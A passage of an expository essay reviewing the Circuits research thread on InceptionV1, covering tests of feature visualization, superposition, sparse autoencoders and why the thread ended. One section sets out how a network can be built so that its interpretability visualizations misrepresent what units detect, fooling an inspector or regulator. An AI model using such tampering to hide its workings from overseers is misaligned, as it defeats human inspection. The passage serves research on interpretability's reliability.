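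The experiment had 323 participants, recruited online, and the analysis used 50 for each kind of reference image. Participants were right 67% of the time with visualizations and 60% with no reference images. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualizations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

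Some of this success didn't require any knowledge of the neuron. Always choosing the copy in which the patch hid the less varied part of the image was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible. Accuracy with visualizations was about four percentage points higher.

The square patches were imprecise because their size and shape were fixed. They could cover several features or only part of the relevant one, and for some images the two copies had similar activations. The experiment also didn't include the ten curve detectors, which are in a 5×5 branch, because its units came from the 3×3 and pooling branches. It is better evidence about a typical neuron known from its pictures than about the neurons the thread studied for months.

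### A feather unit that draws a donut

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether someone could make feature visualization show the wrong thing. They gave InceptionV1 a small circuit that behaves differently for photographs and optimized images. The circuit works because the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart at every step of the optimization.

A simplified version uses two existing units, D for donuts and F for feathers, and a new classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. Two further units compute B = ReLU(D − 100E) and C = ReLU(F − 100(1 − E)). The final unit, A, adds B and C. With invented activations, this gives:

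| Image | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimized image of a feather | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimized image of a donut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Geirhos and colleagues built circuits that make a unit's feature visualization misrepresent what the unit detects in photographs. In one example, a unit detects feathers, but its visualization shows a donut. They used such circuits to shuffle the visualizations of the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

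They also fooled visualization without a classifier. In the residual network ResNet-50, they added units that stay inactive for ordinary images and switch on only at the much higher activations that optimization reaches. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that the Circuits group studied, so these experiments don't show that its visualizations were wrong. They matter more to a regulator inspecting a network that someone else trained. The regulator would have a better chance of detecting tampering with the thread's other methods. The photographs that strongly activate unit A would show feathers, and by following the unit's weights backwards, the regulator would find two very large connections to a unit that separates photographs from optimized images.

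### Different paths through an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar problem in the ordinary InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how the network recognizes airplanes, it should activate much the same units in each layer as a photograph of an airplane does. To test this, they ranked each layer's activations for two images and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, then rescaled the result so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0.

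For example, suppose two airplane photographs have a correlation of 0.5 in some layer, and an airplane photograph and a pizza photograph have a correlation of 0.3. If an airplane photograph and the airplane visualization have a correlation of 0.34, the score is (0.34 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.2.

Through the first two thirds of the network, the real scores were close to zero, meaning that a photograph was about as similar to the visualization of its own class as to photographs of unrelated things. The scores rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

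That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The experiment covered only units in the last layer, because each one has a known class. A curve detector has far fewer layers before it in which the paths could separate. The score also compares whole layers. An optimized image has strange colours and no ordinary background, so it could differ from a photograph in hundreds of units that have little to do with airplanes and still match it in the few that matter. One could check this by weighting each unit by its effect on the airplane output.

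Still, the result is a problem for visualizations of deep units. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that optimized images might differ in simple features such as colour, but the scores stayed low far into the layers where researchers had described detectors of more complex features.

They also proved that no refinement could make the method reliable in general. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10. Guessing 5 for every image will never be wrong by more than 5. For neural networks in general, no rule that uses the two images with the lowest and highest activations can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, or guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the minimum or the maximum. Two neurons could share both extreme images, but a picture of a clock could produce an activation of 9 in one and 1 in the other.

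A proof about guarantees doesn't show how often visualizations mislead in practice, and people who used them did better than chance in both experiments. The proof also assumes that the viewer has only the extreme images and general knowledge of the kind of function, but the Circuits researchers had the weights and thousands of photographs as well.

### What a visualization can establish

Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization "establishes a causal link". This is still true of the optimized image, since the optimized donut makes unit A fire even in the altered network. But it doesn't follow that donuts in photographs make unit A fire, or that the part of the image a person recognizes is the part that makes the unit fire.

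Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other methods. They noted that Olah and colleagues had also advised combining methods. Checking against photographs isn't a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate a network's dataset examples too.

The evidence for curve detectors depends little on the visualizations. Drawn curves also caused the neurons to fire, and the researchers chose them without optimizing anything against the network. The experiments on 3b:379 included photographs at every level of activation. Drawings, like visualizations, differ from photographs, but the drawings and photographs have different weaknesses as evidence, and both supported the conclusion that the neurons detect curves.

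The arguments from weights are less independent of visualization than they look, because they rely on the names of earlier neurons, which often came from visualizations. In early vision, a neuron is only a few layers from the first filters, which one can read directly in terms of colour and brightness. A dog-head detector is many layers from the pixels, so its circuit diagram depends on more names that nobody tested separately.

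### GoogLeNet against newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks with more training data are easier to understand, as they might be if they had more neurons to spare for each feature. They used the earlier task of choosing between two photographs to compare GoogLeNet (their name for InceptionV1) with eight newer or larger models, including residual networks and vision transformers. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

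None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Participants scored around 80% with photographs for all of them, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Participants again did better with photographs than with visualizations for every model tested with both. Researchers had developed the visualization method largely on GoogLeNet, which may have given GoogLeNet an advantage in the visualization tests, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network.

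The scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder. For two versions of ResNet-50, they replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones nearer the middle of the activation range. At the first step, the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of images did, but performance with photographs dropped a long way and performance with visualizations fell almost to chance.

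GoogLeNet wasn't part of this harder test, but the result suggests that naming a neuron from its top few images is risky in general, because those images may reveal little about its weaker responses. *Curve Detectors* avoided this problem by sampling weaker responses. For most neurons in the thread, nobody published a comparable sample.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images.

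This reverses the ranking of those two models. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80% in the 2023 study, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when each model is measured from its new baseline. Colin and colleagues didn't retest GoogLeNet, so nobody knows how much of its score came from the same shortcut. The finding that newer networks were no easier to interpret may still hold, but small differences between models in the 2023 study are not reliable.

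Colin and colleagues left the pair of photographs out of their own experiments. Some participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active, and others described the feature in words. The tests covered sparse autoencoder features, rather than single neurons, from six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, an ordinary classifier (ViT-B) scored 86, and four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80.

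A network's performance on visual tasks didn't predict how interpretable its features were, though six models is a small sample. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last both on the clicking task and in how well people's descriptions agreed. Feeling that you understand a feature is therefore weak evidence that you do, and much of the thread's taxonomy depended on a few researchers having that feeling.

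### Chosen examples and claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had warned about this feeling in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that attractive pictures can give researchers a false sense of understanding, and that researchers can read their existing beliefs into them. Inspecting pictures by eye also makes it easy to choose the convincing ones, even unintentionally. They listed Olah and colleagues' work among the single-neuron studies that based claims solely on visualizations or other qualitative evidence.

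They illustrated the risk with a neuron that responds to random noise. The optimal image for it could be a plain grey square, though the images it responds to most strongly look like television static. A person who saw only the square would completely misunderstand what the neuron detects.

Leavitt and Morcos also objected that finding a neuron with some property is little evidence of whether the network needs it. They cited earlier experiments in which neurons that responded selectively to particular classes seemed no more important than others when researchers removed them. They had also trained networks with a penalty on such selectivity and found that the networks could do without most of it. These results show why a neuron's clear response doesn't prove that it has an important role, though they don't directly undermine curve detectors, since curves occur in many classes and a good curve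 detector needn't be selective for any of them.

One proposed kind of test, with curves as the example, would remove neurons and measure the change in accuracy. If the network relies on individual curve neurons, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. If the network relies on curve features spread across neurons, removing a suitable combination should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons. Either result would count against one of the two explanations. The thread never published this experiment.

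Olah and colleagues had already replied in general terms in March 2020 that circuits are "very much falsifiable", since researchers can edit the weights and check their predictions. They also said that for a small enough circuit, a claim about its behaviour becomes a question of mathematics. Mathematics can show what a set of weights will output for given inputs, but not whether "dog snout" is the right name for one of those inputs.

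The thread's best defence against the charge of choosing convenient examples was the clickable weight explorer for the early-vision catalogue. Readers could use it to catch a bad choice, but it doesn't show how many there were. Finding out would require drawing neurons at random and checking their names.

Borowski and colleagues came closest to such a check. They compared randomly selected InceptionV1 units with units that they or earlier researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That is encouraging, although the experiment had only ten participants and the hand-picked units all came from pooling branches. It also measured whether people could match pictures, not whether the catalogue's names were correct.

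By 2026, the standard had moved towards interventions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that causal and mechanistic work meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than other interpretability research, and rates its hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable. It also says that a claim needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure before anyone can use it to find and fix a fault. The thread's curve work had fairly clear criteria, but researchers later found curve features spread over several neurons, which makes it less certain that the single neuron was the right unit.

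### Ablation, prediction and the share explained

Researchers who propose a circuit now have three common ways to test whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network does. They can ablate parts of it, use it to predict responses to images that weren't used to find it, or measure how much of the network's behaviour it accounts for.

The last of these requires a baseline. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of images right, and 10% when all the components under study are switched off. If switching on only the proposed circuit raises accuracy to 55%, the circuit recovers (55 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 75%, of the lost performance. The figure depends on how the components are switched off. Setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching largely avoids this problem.

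The thread used parts of all three tests, but mostly on a small scale:

| Test | What the thread's researchers reported |
|---|---|
| Ablation | *Curve Detectors* mentions editing circuits but gives no measurements. Olah's talk has one sentence on removing a dog-head detector. |
| Prediction on new cases | Sorting more than 800 photographs for 3b:379 without seeing its activations; drawn stimuli for two families; forecasts about networks with built-in rotation and with four branches |
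| Share explained | Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the average activation of 3b:379. There is no figure for the accuracy of the whole classifier. |

The forecasts about new networks are the most impressive checks, because the researchers couldn't have adjusted them to fit images they had already seen. The retraining experiments in *Weight Banding* were also interventions, but on whole networks rather than circuits. The handwritten curve network couldn't show that InceptionV1 needs its own curve detectors to classify photographs.

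Ablation would have left some questions open. Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that a trained network has adapted to having all its neurons, so damage after removing one doesn't prove that a network trained without it would do worse. Little or no damage would also be ambiguous, because other neurons may do the same job. For example, two neighbouring curve detectors respond to overlapping ranges of orientation, so removing either might have little effect even if the family as a whole is essential.

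*Certified Circuits* shows how much methods of checking had advanced by 2026, but the Circuits group could have run simpler versions of the paper's tests in 2020. A few hundred photographs of animals facing each way would have been enough to test the dog-head circuit.

### Comments in the journal and tests outside it

Distill had invited critical commentary, and the neuroscientists Nolan and Hawes contributed a comment on *Branch Specialization*. According to Dynamically Typed, they saw a "striking parallel" between the specialized branches and the separate pathways of the cortex.

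Their comment was mainly about what the finding might mean for neuroscience. A parallel with the brain can't show whether the branches or their larger filters cause the grouping, or whether another person would have sorted the neurons the same way.

The journal wasn't fully independent of the thread either, because Olah was one of Distill's editors. When Distill later announced a hiatus, it acknowledged that publishing articles by its own editors created a conflict of interest, which handing the decision to another editor didn't entirely remove. It also said that critics sometimes faulted it for publishing too many of these articles.

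The most demanding outside tests were published elsewhere, and the Circuits group helped with some of them. According to the papers' acknowledgments, Olah gave Borowski and colleagues clarifications on Distill's Slack channel, and Schubert provided technical details for the 2021 study of covered photographs. Zimmermann and Brendel co-wrote all four studies from 2020 to 2023 that tested visualizations, so these studies are not fully independent of one another. Colin and colleagues, a separate group, found the flaw in the forced-choice task only in 2026.

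## What did studying single neurons miss?

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No single name fits all three, unlike the different pictures that activate a neuron for dogs' heads facing either way. Feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things, so Olah and colleagues rejected the explanation that the neuron detects a subtle cue common to all three, such as a shiny curved surface. They considered polysemantic neurons like this one a major challenge for the Circuits project.

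The problem is worst when researchers try to interpret weights. A single weight between two neurons with five meanings each applies to all 25 pairs of meanings, and a chain of three such neurons has 125 paths. Suppose 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, had a weight of 0.8 to a later neuron that responds to trucks and kittens. It makes sense for car fronts to support trucks and cat faces to support kittens, but the same weight also makes cat legs support trucks. The weight doesn't show which of the six pairs matter to the network and which are side effects that other neurons have to correct. A diagram with an arrow from "car front" to "truck" would show only one of the six.

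Olah and colleagues found a circuit that separates cars from dogs before mixing them. The car detector in mixed4c, which detects windows above wheels, responds only to cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of building another pure car detector. The mixing therefore doesn't seem to result from difficulty in separating the two computations, and Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate".

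"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" uses the term superposition for spreading a feature across neurons that also detect other things, and suggests that this saves neurons for more important tasks. The car circuit, in which dog neurons also carry a car signal, is a good example, but it is only one circuit. The paper reports no experiment that removed the car signal from the dog neurons to see whether later layers then failed to recognize cars.

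### Six features in four neurons

The activations of n neurons at one position in the image are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. At most n directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another. If every feature had its own perpendicular direction, a later neuron could respond to one feature without responding to any of the others, but the layer could represent only n features. Olah and colleagues pointed out that the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

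In this invented example, four neurons store six features, each as a pair of active neurons:

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Features that share a neuron are 60 degrees apart, and the others are 90 degrees apart. A neuron in the next layer detects cars by adding A and B, subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU. A car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and each of the other five features gives zero. The same rule works for every pair, so the next layer can detect all six features correctly if only one is present at a time.

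If a dog and a bird appear together, all four neurons fire at 1, and the car reader also outputs 1. A car with a clock, or a boat with a cup, would produce the same activations, so no later neuron could distinguish the pairs. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. In their example, Olah and colleagues likewise said the network could recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs didn't co-occur.

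Someone who catalogued this layer neuron by neuron would write four entries, such as "A responds to cars, dogs and boats". All four would be correct, but none would name a feature that the next layer uses. The thread's plan to explain InceptionV1 through its 10,000 or so neurons would work only if there were about as many features as neurons. Under superposition there could be many more features, and pictures of individual neurons wouldn't reveal them.

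The thread's first claim allowed for this, since it defined features as directions. The glossary of "Zoom In" gives a formula for the weight between two directions, n₁Wn₂ᵀ, which adds up the weights between their neurons in proportion to each neuron's share. In the example, the car direction has a weight of 2 to the car reader, and the dog direction has a weight of 1. Someone who knew the six directions could calculate a separate weight for each meaning, but finding the directions was difficult.

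### Unfolding a layer with a sparse autoencoder

Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might "unfold" a trained network into pure features, or train networks that don't become polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to attempt this unfolding, one layer at a time. It takes a list of activations x and computes f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), which has one number for each of many features. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_d f + b_d, where each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.

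Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the quantity that training reduces as a squared error plus a penalty on active features. A common version is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The error term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and λ sets how heavily activity is penalised. In the four-neuron example, a car produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). An SAE whose features were the four neurons would need f = 1 for A and f = 1 for B, giving a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a feature of length 1 pointing halfway between A and B would need only that feature, at an activation of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, so the loss is lower for the SAE with the car direction.

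Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a 2024 workshop paper. She took training data from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, sampling positions with large activations more often because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce small ones. Training used five billion activations. Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as the layer had neurons.

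She covered only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b to save computation. The 5×5 branch has 96 neurons, so an eightfold expansion gives 768 features. She also had to repair a widely available PyTorch copy of InceptionV1, because small errors in a normalization step had changed its behaviour significantly. She judged what a feature detected by looking at randomly chosen photographs from ten ranges of activation, much as the Distill group had done for 3b:379.

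When she showed the network drawn curves, some SAE features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The SAEs also split several neurons that had been hard to name or seemed to have more than one meaning:

| Neuron | What it seemed to detect | What the SAE separated |
|---|---|---|
| 44 of conv2d1 | The Distill group couldn't categorize it | Brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast, complex Gabor filters |
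| 3b:376 | Boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle |
| 3b:359 | Curves at two very different orientations | Two single-curve detectors and a double-curve detector |

Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE, because an SAE that had fully separated the neuron's meanings should have left only the two single curves. She trained two more SAEs with higher values of λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose. This supports her suspicion, and it also shows that the choice of λ affects which features appear.

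*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* is a collection of examples, and Gorton called it a very early report. She thought the examples were representative but didn't try to show this systematically. The paper doesn't report what share of the features a person could name, or any test of whether the classifier gets worse without one of the new curve features. An SAE trained on one branch also can't separate features spread over several branches, and she later found that such features were more common than she had expected.

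### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried the other remedy at OpenAI. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many features at once.

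The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. They removed a component by holding it at its average activation. The circuits that remained had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

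The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, finds the opening mark and passes its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If 2 of 10 tokens are open brackets, the average is 0.2, but if 2 of 40 are, it is only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the unpruned model did. They also made it add an extra closing bracket by putting an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment.

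These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to work for the most capable models. They picked circuits to examine by hand partly because those circuits looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over components that also did other things. Training can reduce superposition, but this method hasn't eliminated it even in small models.

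*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that Drori repeated the weight-sparse experiments and found that the small, interpretable circuits could be unfaithful to what the model computes.

Turner and colleagues tested whether a large weight indicates an important connection. They trained an ordinary one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated about 331 million "virtual weights" between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Like the thread's expanded weights, these are products of the matrices that link two components. All the information in the model passes through a channel of 256 numbers, so unrelated components can have a large weight between them, as the dog direction and the car reader do in the four-neuron example. Turner and colleagues call such a weight an interference weight if it is useless or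 harmful.

The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the outputs favours "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights were useful.

Turner and colleagues found a better guide in a weight's "effectiveness", an estimate of how much the predictions would change without it. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss by only 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Even so, roughly half of the weights in a random sample helped a little on average. That would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a single-layer model, far more than the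 number of parameters in the original model.

The thread's circuit diagrams usually started from the largest weights. InceptionV1's bottlenecks are narrow channels too, so its expanded weights could also include interference, though a result from a tiny language model can't show how much. Hamblin and colleagues' pruning experiments on image classifiers also found that the size of a weight was a poorer guide than its estimated effect. The curve circuit is somewhat less open to this problem because its large weights form a pattern that repeats at ten orientations, and a handwritten copy of the pattern detected curves. Circuits that rest on a few large weights and no further test are more doubtful.

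### Ten curve detectors or one curve feature?

The ten curve-detecting neurons could be samples from a single feature, because orientation varies continuously. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a curve feature whose orientation falls between those of two neurons, a larger SAE might find more features between them. As a drawn curve rotates through a full circle, the layer's activations trace a closed loop. Researchers call a continuous shape like this a feature manifold, and each detector responds to one stretch of it. In the simplest case, two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, specify any orientation θ.

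Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn addressed the general question in a July 2024 note, *What is a linear representation? What is a multidimensional feature?* (as listed in *The Geometric Wall*, 2026). Olah also co-wrote *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a language model counts. In 2024, Gorton posted evidence on social media that the curve features in InceptionV1 form a manifold.

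An SAE can't represent a loop as one feature, because each of its features is a single direction. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a plain circle and found that each feature covered a short arc. The total loss kept falling slightly as they allowed more features, up to several dozen.

An SAE could therefore add features for a common manifold instead of for something rarer. Suppose curves occur in 10% of patches, and one more curve feature would reduce the loss on those patches by 0.01. The average gain is 0.001. An object that occurs in 0.05% of patches has no feature yet, and adding one would reduce the loss on those patches by 0.9, for an average gain of 0.00045. Training would favour another curve detector. In an extreme simulation, an SAE with room for 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones.

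Michaud and colleagues didn't know whether this happens in real networks. When they let the points vary in strength as well as angle, which may be more realistic, the SAEs stopped subdividing early. Either way, the number of curve detectors in an SAE depends partly on its size and on λ. Gorton's extra detectors show that mixed3b contains information about curves in the gaps, but we can't infer from them how many curve features the network has.

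Gorton tried to build the rotations into the method instead. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), she trained a variant of the SAE that takes mixed3b's activations for one image and predicts the activations for 32 versions of it (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each feature then includes a record of how the layer responds to each version. To compare two features, she rotated or reflected one record in all 32 ways and kept the best match, so two curve detectors at different angles count as nearly the same.

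The features formed clusters that largely matched the families the Distill group had drawn up by hand, and the clusters were clearer than those from an ordinary SAE. The records also showed each feature's symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn. These results support the hand-made families, since training used none of their names. But the method treats rotated copies as equivalent from the start, and Gorton gave no measure of how well the clusters and families agree.

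Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Nick Cammarata, the first author of *Curve Detectors*, went further in *Structuring Sparsity*. They argued that the curve neurons and Gorton's SAE features are all fragments of one curve manifold. They replaced the SAE's single directions with blocks of several directions. Their method keeps the few blocks with the strongest total response and sets the others to zero, but does not penalize individual directions inside an active block. The strength of a block shows whether its feature is present, and the position within the block shows which variant it is.

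With 16 dimensions per block, a single block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues then split the block's response into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn of the curve. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in total. Fel and colleagues described these waves as a discovery about how the network encodes orientation, and reported that the pattern was far from random.

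But ten ordinary detectors would produce a similar pattern. Suppose each detector's response is ReLU(cos d − 0.5), where d is the angle between the curve and the detector's preferred orientation. The response is highest at d = 0 and reaches zero at 60 degrees. For ten such detectors spaced evenly around the circle, the first three waves account for about 61%, 30% and 8% of the variation. We would therefore expect such waves from any family with smooth, overlapping tuning curves. A block of 16 dimensions is also large enough to hold all ten neurons. The more telling result is that the method put the whole family in one block without using any information about which detectors belonged together.

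Fel and colleagues have better evidence that blocks can be useful in general. In artificial data made by adding known manifolds together, their methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each manifold, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. However, the data followed the assumption behind the blocks. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did.

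In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used manifolds to explain several common complaints about SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same network often learn different features, which makes sense if there are many equally good ways to divide up a loop. Changing a model's behaviour through one feature often works poorly, perhaps because pushing the activations in a single direction moves them off the manifold. A feature that covers one small stretch of the manifold may also be hard to name on its own. They found SAEs dividing manifolds this way in both language models and artificial data, often with many redundant features active at once.

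This account is plausible, but it comes mostly from one group. The interpretability company Goodfire produced much of the work on blocks and on SAEs' trouble with manifolds, including that of Michaud and colleagues, and several authors worked on more than one of the papers. The complaints could also have other causes, such as features too rare for the SAE to learn well.

The thread already partly treated curves as a single feature, since it explained the ten neurons as one family. The block adds the orientations between the neurons, including the gaps. One could test whether the classifier uses this extra information by removing the ten neurons from one copy of InceptionV1 and the block's ten most important directions from another.

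## Why did the thread stop in 2021?

The thread never formally ended. Its last article, on weight banding, came out on 8 April 2021, and its index page still has a notice to expect more articles and expert comments. Interest was growing, and the Slack channel's membership had roughly doubled between the two curve articles. But few members were doing the research. In his 2020 talk, Olah counted about ten researchers working on circuits projects, and the citation for the whole thread lists nine authors. In 2020, five of the nine were on Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team.

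None of the nine seems to have published an explanation of why the articles stopped. The reasons have to come from what they said about other decisions, and from the order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | Olah builds the first prototypes of the curve experiments |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei and some colleagues are leaving |
| 27 January to 4 February 2021 | Three articles appear |
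| 5 and 8 April 2021 | The last two articles appear |
| 2 July 2021 | Distill goes on hiatus |
| 22 December 2021 | Anthropic publishes the first paper of a new thread, on language models |

### Articles that never appeared

The group planned three articles on curve detectors, covering their behaviour, their circuits and a comparison across models, and published the first two. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said the group had written "an entire two papers" on them, so the third had still not appeared almost two years after the thread's last article.

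That article could have provided the systematic comparison missing from the thread's weakest claim, universality. The comparison of high-low frequency detectors in four networks is only a partial substitute, because it covers a different family of neurons. The promised analysis of the dog-head circuit, which would have tested the circuit by editing weights, didn't appear in the thread either.

Other work existed only as drafts, several of which Olah mentioned in a 2020 talk. He also mentioned unpublished research by Gabriel Goh on studying the differences between two networks, so that researchers wouldn't have to start from scratch with each new model. In the same talk, Olah set the challenge to "fully understand" a single neural network, named InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate, and asked how one would define success. His count of about 3,000 neurons understood out of 10,000 seems to be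 the last the team published.

One forthcoming paper he mentioned, by Jacob Hilton on when meaningful features form, probably did come out. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Olah cited a paper by Hilton in which features became easier to interpret as the training data became more diverse.

### Leaving OpenAI

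In its December announcement, OpenAI (2020) named only Amodei, its vice president of research, and said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Commenters on the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* reported that Olah had announced his own departure on Twitter. In the 2021 interview, Wiblin introduced Olah as having led OpenAI's interpretability team "until last December", before helping to start Anthropic.

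Five of the nine articles came out after that, so his departure didn't stop the thread at once. They may mostly have been older work that the group was finishing. The second curve article, *Curve Circuits*, appeared in January 2021, about two and a half years after Olah's first prototypes, and states that much of the research predated the decision to divide it into separate papers. Clearing a backlog without starting anything new would explain why a burst of publications was followed by silence.

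This is an inference, though. Four other people had been first authors of articles in the thread by April 2021, and in principle they could have continued it without Olah. We would need a record of what each of them worked on that spring to know whether the group had broken up or had just run out of nearly finished drafts.

### The journal closes

The last Circuits article came out almost three months before Distill announced its hiatus. Under the hiatus notice, published threads could continue, so the researchers were not required to stop.

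Olah and Nick Cammarata, who did much of the research on curves, were two of the four people who drafted Distill's notice, so its reasons give some idea of the conditions they worked under. The notice described repeated burnout among the journal's volunteers. Editors had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, on top of their regular jobs, and then had to decide whether to accept the work of someone they had been mentoring. As the editors tired, reviews became slower and more like those at an ordinary journal.

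The editors had also stopped believing in the idea behind Distill, that publication in a journal would make universities and other institutions take interactive articles seriously. They now thought that open-minded institutions would value a good article wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would ignore it anyway. They thought the main obstacle to producing more interactive articles was that they took a lot of effort and a rare combination of scientific and design skills.

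The Circuits thread had tried to reduce that effort by publishing early-stage research in short pieces. It only partly succeeded, since the first curve article took months and contained many custom interactive diagrams. Exhausted editors who were also authors may well have had less energy for the thread, even before July. But the notice doesn't mention the thread's progress, and Olah started another series within months despite the burnout.

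Distill announced a one-year hiatus that it might extend indefinitely. Its home page now says the journal operated from 2016 to 2021 and is on "indefinite hiatus". Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the successor series, says that its researchers would previously have submitted their articles to Distill, but published them on their own website because of the hiatus. The hiatus therefore explains where the next articles appeared much better than it explains why their subject changed.

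### From photographs to text

The best first-hand evidence is about the switch to language models, which Olah said in the interview he had made "very recently". His work on them was still preliminary, but he had already reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits, and it had seemed quite easy.

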